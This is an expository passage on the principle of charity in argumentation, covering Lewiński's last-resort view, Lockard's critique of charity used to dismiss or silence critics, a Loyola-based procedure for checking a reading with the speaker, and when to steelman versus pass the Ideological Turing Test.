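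If "some" means at least one, a single ticket makes the first student's statement true, and the objection that only one person got in misses the point. If "some" means three or more, as it usually suggests, the objection is good. An onlooker who reads the first student charitably therefore makes the second look unfair or confused, and one who reads the second charitably makes the first look wrong.

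Lewiński would use charity only after everything else has failed. The onlooker should first look for a clear meaning in the text and context, then for a reading that both sides accept, and then for one that is fair to both. If none exists, the choice should depend on the setting. In a criminal trial, any doubt about what the prosecutor's argument means should count against the prosecution. A teacher should normally give a student making an argument the benefit of the doubt.

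Lewiński also thinks that the arguers themselves have no duty to be charitable, since they are supposed to test each other's positions and may start with the weakest point. Stevens disagrees, arguing that they also owe each other a hearing. Cuevas Alvear and Jiménez (2025), in *Dialectic, Argumentation and the Principle of Charity*, draw on Davidson to answer Lewiński. They accept that charity doesn't help an onlooker decide which of two opposing claims to favour, but argue that people couldn't meaningfully disagree without it.

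Arguers can exploit the paradox by accusing their critics of being uncharitable. According to Stevens, Lockard (2022) points out that this accusation lets someone dismiss an objection without showing why it fails. The critic then has to find a version of the argument that survives her own objection, or look unintelligent or unkind. Bensinger makes the same complaint about arguments online. Lockard adds that people demand charity disproportionately from members of minorities who criticize mainstream views.

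Lockard (2023) argues that generous readings can silence people too. Mainstream readers often reinterpret a minority speaker's argument until it resembles something they already believe. Because this version is more comfortable, it may become better known than the original, and readers may then miss the speaker's challenge. Speakers have trouble objecting because they seem to be complaining about being treated kindly.

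### Checking the reading with the speaker

Pruś and Sikora (2023), in *The Dialectical Principle of Charity*, propose that arguers follow a few steps to make sure that they understand each other and that no bias has misled them. They base their proposal on a rule that Ignatius Loyola, the founder of the Jesuits, wrote in the sixteenth century for people giving and receiving his spiritual exercises. In the translation that The Jesuit Post's *Jesuit 101* (2022) quotes, the rule has this order:

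1. Be readier to put a good interpretation on a statement than to condemn it as false.
2. If no acceptable interpretation is available, ask the speaker how he understands it.
3. If he is in error, correct him kindly.
4. If that isn't enough, use other appropriate means.

Unlike a steelman, this procedure can end with the listener finding that the speaker is wrong. But a listener who has found a sensible reading need not ask about it, so she may credit the speaker with an idea he never had without either of them noticing. The forum post *Doing principle-of-charity better* therefore advises people never to apply charity silently. A listener should say that the statement makes no sense to her as it stands and ask whether the speaker meant the reading she suspects. She can also answer both readings at once.

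Stevens points out that a listener will ask for clarification only if she notices that the words could mean something else, and that some speakers need help to state their argument better. But a listener who offers help may give away the answer, as a leading question to the geneticist would. In another of Lewiński's examples, an arguer struggles to clarify an ambiguous argument until someone in the audience suggests a reading on which the argument is sound. The arguer replies that this is what he was trying to say, though he hadn't managed to put it so elegantly.

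The defender in the VNM dispute asked for the correction only after the critic had explained that the two results were separate. Bensinger concedes that vagueness about charity may help in such cases, because it lets people drop a false view with little embarrassment and say they had meant the better one all along. The critic may be glad to allow this, but he learns little about what the defender originally meant. He would have learned more by first asking what the defender thought the VNM theorem showed.

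### Which rule for which purpose

Someone who wants to test a claim should make the arguments on both sides as strong as she can, including arguments that nobody has yet made. She doesn't need to attribute the improved versions to anyone. For example, whether people can escape a Dutch book by ignoring bets doesn't depend on who confused the two theorems.

A listener who wants to understand a person should aim to pass the Ideological Turing Test, and should check her summary with him if she can. Stevens recommends also taking his argument seriously. The listener first works out why it seems strong to him, given how he sees the world, and then looks for a way it could also be a reason for her. If she can find one only by turning his argument into a different one, she has found an objection. Stevens thinks that either step on its own is harmful, because a listener who only asks what would persuade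 her ends up hearing her own opinions, and one who only studies his outlook treats him as a specimen.

A listener deciding how far to trust a speaker should rely mainly on what the speaker said before anyone helped him. Suppose a defender of an argument cites the von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) theorem when he should have cited a Dutch book argument. A critic who silently corrects this and thinks no more about it discards evidence about the defender's competence. The critic can accept the correction for the sake of the argument, but he should hear the defender explain the VNM theorem unaided before relying on anything else the defender says about it.
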